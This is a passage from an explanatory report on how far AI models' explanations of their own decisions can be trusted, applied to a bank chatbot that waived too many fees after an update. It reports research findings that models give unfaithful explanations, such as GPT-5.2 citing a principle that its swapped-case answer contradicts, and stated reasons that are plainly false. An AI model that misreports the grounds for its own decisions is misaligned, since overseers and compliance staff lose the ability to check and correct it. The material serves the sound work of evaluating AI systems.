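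The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what each model would answer in a similar case that differed in one or two details. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate, and the researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest one possible:

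gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

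But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men. A compliance officer who accepted the stated principle would have missed a possible case of sex discrimination.

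Such cases do not seem to reflect a general pattern of hiding bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation, and no more misleading than usual about sex, race or age. The models in the study are about a year old, and newer ones may explain themselves better. However, the larger commercial models did not consistently explain themselves better than the smaller ones.

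An experiment can also test a stated reason directly. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates with short profiles and to name a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead.

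In one group of three models, there were about 3.6 times as many cases where only the missing fact got the candidate chosen as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. This suggests that the stated reasons had some effect, but the result did not recur in a second group of three models. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

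A model that criticises itself convincingly is not necessarily more reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their choices after being told the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. The experiment did not test whether the model would have done better on a second attempt after criticising itself.

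Models' reports about their own state, such as "I'm uncertain", are also unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording a task could change these reports even when the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same. A chatbot's assurance that it now follows the fee policy is therefore poor evidence that it does.

Asking for reasons can change the behaviour under investigation. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to give reasons first is therefore another update, which the bank should test like any other.

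A model's explanation is most useful as a hypothesis. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple test that changes something in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the edit. Suppose the chatbot attributes its fee waivers to customers' loyalty. Engineers could take 200 chats in which it waived a fee and delete every mention of how long the person had been a customer. If it still waives the fee in 190 of them, loyalty was at most a minor reason.

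The engineers would also need a control, such as deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because almost any edit can change a model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves. This matters less for the bank because the deletion test still measures how much a mention of loyalty affects waivers, whatever it shows about the explanation.

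### Whether explanations help non-specialists

The observers in Mayne and colleagues' experiment were AI models, so compliance staff might benefit more or less from the same explanations than the models did. Rastogi cites mixed evidence on people. In one study, people did poorly at predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations, but a later study reported otherwise.

People may also fail to predict a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its explanation. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer may not reveal.

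Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a complete account of a complex model would be too long to be useful to most readers. They suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better than technical explanations. They also cite a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

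The bank could test its own explanation by adapting Mayne and colleagues' method. It would give the explanation to half of a group of compliance staff, then ask the whole group to predict whether the chatbot waived the fee in 20 unfamiliar chats. About half of the chats should contain a waiver, because in a random sample people could be right about 98% of the time by always answering no. If the staff who received the explanation do no better than the others, the explanation has not helped them understand the chatbot, even if they find it clear.

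### "Reasoned that it should proceed"

The wording of an explanation can also mislead. In its school bus recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the software found that the car might be in the way and then "reasoned that it should proceed". The phrase is easy to follow and correctly conveys that the car moved because of a calculation, not because a sensor failed or the brakes slipped.

But "reasoned" may suggest that the software weighed the children's safety against the bus's progress, as a human driver might. The report describes no such comparison. The word can also suggest that Waymo recovered a chain of reasons from the software, and it draws attention away from the people who decided how the software should set priorities.

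Waymo used a better word, "prioritize", when it described the remedy. Engineers can check which of two actions the software prioritizes by putting it in a situation where the two conflict. The account of the defect could have used the same word and said that the software calculated that the car might be blocking another vehicle, prioritized clearing the way, and moved the car.

The word "reasoned" may describe a car more accurately than a chatbot, since driving software can explicitly compare possible moves before choosing one. Some language models also write out what looks like reasoning before they answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. The bank should therefore avoid writing that its chatbot "decided to be generous" and instead write that it "waived fees more often when customers complained", which somebody can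 check by counting.

### What bank supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced the 2011 guidance, which had been the main US text on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new text as more flexible. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it.

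Under the guidance, banks should assess whether a model's design is sound, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. The guidance does not require a theory of how every model works, and interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models. A bank that buys a model should still try to understand its design, data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

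The guidance doesn't formally apply to the bank's chatbot. It covers credit-scoring models and other conventional AI, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose suitable controls for these themselves. In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the three regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of such systems.

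On 4 November, examiners received a more specific framework, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for AI. The framework suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. According to the OCC, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the chatbot's power to waive fees matters more than the size of its model.

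Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may look at. For example, a bank may reassess a system after a material change and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. According to the framework, AI can make an outcome harder to explain, but the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

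The bank cannot pass these obligations on to its vendor. Under guidance that federal agencies proposed in September 2026, banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated banking activities (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The proposal is not final, and the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December (Newsroom America, *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

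Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper predates all of these documents. It cites a handbook in which the OCC told banks to determine whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use. The OCC withdrew that handbook in April 2026, but the paper's broader analysis still applies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that, somewhat ironically, existing rules give a model that is hard to explain a higher risk rating, which makes an explanation more important. They also point out that some rules require banks to follow a set process when a model changes but don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model.

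When a bank cannot fully understand a vendor's model, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers the model unfit for use, whereas Japan's guidelines allow the bank to validate it with the best information available. The Emirati rule would probably exclude most chatbots built on commercial language models.

### Whether test results can replace an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in which supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would have to test frequently whether the model's output is stable, monitor the model, keep people in charge and be ready to switch it off.

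There are good reasons to rely on tests in this way. Another team can repeat a test, but an account of what happened inside a model may be impossible to check. A plausible but incomplete explanation can also do harm. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they thought they had found the only cause of a fault, and Claude's answers got worse. And if a bank had to explain a behaviour fully before acting on it, customers would be exposed to it for longer.

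The main objection is that a test covers only what its designers thought to measure. The bank counted waivers, but the same update might also have made the chatbot misstate the terms of a loan. Someone who understood the cause might have predicted this second fault and looked for it. Without that understanding, the bank also cannot tell whether the vendor's next update will bring the problem back.

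Test results such as a low error rate also do not explain to a customer why the bank refused them a loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that recent AI policies call for simple explanations to customers and a way for them to complain.

How much explanation the bank needs therefore depends on what it wants to do next. Test evidence is enough to justify the rollback, because the old version has a long record and a mistaken waiver costs little. If the vendor offers a corrected update, the bank should also ask which change caused the problem and what else that change affected. A system that refuses loans should meet a higher standard from the start.

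### An example of an incident statement

The bank's statement can separate these kinds of evidence. The whole case in this draft is invented, including the dates, the version numbers and the staff's reading of the chats.

From 2 to 11 March, the bank's chatbot ran version 8 of the vendor's model and waived a fee in 840 of 40,000 chats, or 2.1%, compared with 0.3% under version 7. The bank restored version 7 on 12 March, and the chatbot waived 31 fees in the next 10,000 chats, or 0.31%. The bank did not change its fees or its waiver policy during this period, so this test established that something in the update to version 8 raised the rate. The bank infers that the update led to about 720 extra waivers, with a likely range of 690 to 750. It also infers that version 8 may treat any complaint about a fee as a sign of financial hardship, which is a valid reason for a waiver. Staff read 100 of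 the 840 chats and found 70 in which the customer complained but did not mention hardship, though they have not yet compared these with chats in which the chatbot refused a waiver. The bank does not know which part of the update raised the rate, because the vendor changed both the weights and the system prompt. It also does not know which of the 840 customers would have received a waiver under version 7, whether version 8 changed the chatbot's behaviour in other ways, or why the vendor's tests did not detect the increase.

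A compliance officer can check everything in the first part against the bank's records without knowing how a language model works. The theory about complaints belongs in the second part because complaints may be just as common in chats without a waiver. If they are, the 70 chats show only that people who ask about fees tend to complain.

Each unknown should have a person responsible for it and a date for the next update, so that it does not stay on the list indefinitely. The bank can look for other changes by sending saved questions about loans and accounts to both versions. Only the vendor can explain its tests, and it is best placed to separate the effects of the new weights from those of the new prompt. If the vendor runs version 8 with the old prompt and the rate falls to 0.3%, the bank can move that item to the first part and write that the rate rose only with the new prompt. The bank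 still would not know whether the new prompt would have had the same effect on version 7.
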